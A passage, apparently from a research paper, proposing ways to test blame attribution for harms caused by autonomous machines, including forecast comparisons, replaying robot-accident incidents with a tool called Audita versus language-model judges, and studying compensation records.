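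Evidence could show how often real harms are ones nobody could foresee or prevent, though it can't settle whether foresight should limit blame. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest estimating epistemic autonomy by comparing people's predictions with the machines', and executive autonomy from records of which actions people approved. A more direct test would be to ask everyone in a feedback loop, including any machine that can answer, for the probabilities of the important outcomes before each decision. Researchers could then see whether these forecasts are more accurate than predictions based only on how often the outcomes usually occur, and whether the forecasts get worse as the machines become more autonomous.

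Replaying incidents would show whether anyone could have prevented them. Du and Chen tested Audita on incidents modelled on public records of robot accidents. It blamed nobody for genuine accidents, whereas language models acting as judges always named somebody. Du and Chen set the correct answers themselves, so the next step is to test Audita on accidents whose causes independent investigators have established. Records of compensation claims would show two things that replay can't: whether victims were paid in full, and whether the parties that paid then changed their systems. If both happened, it would matter little that the shares of blame added up to less than 1. If the same harm kept recurring because no party could stop it, redistributing control would be the better response.
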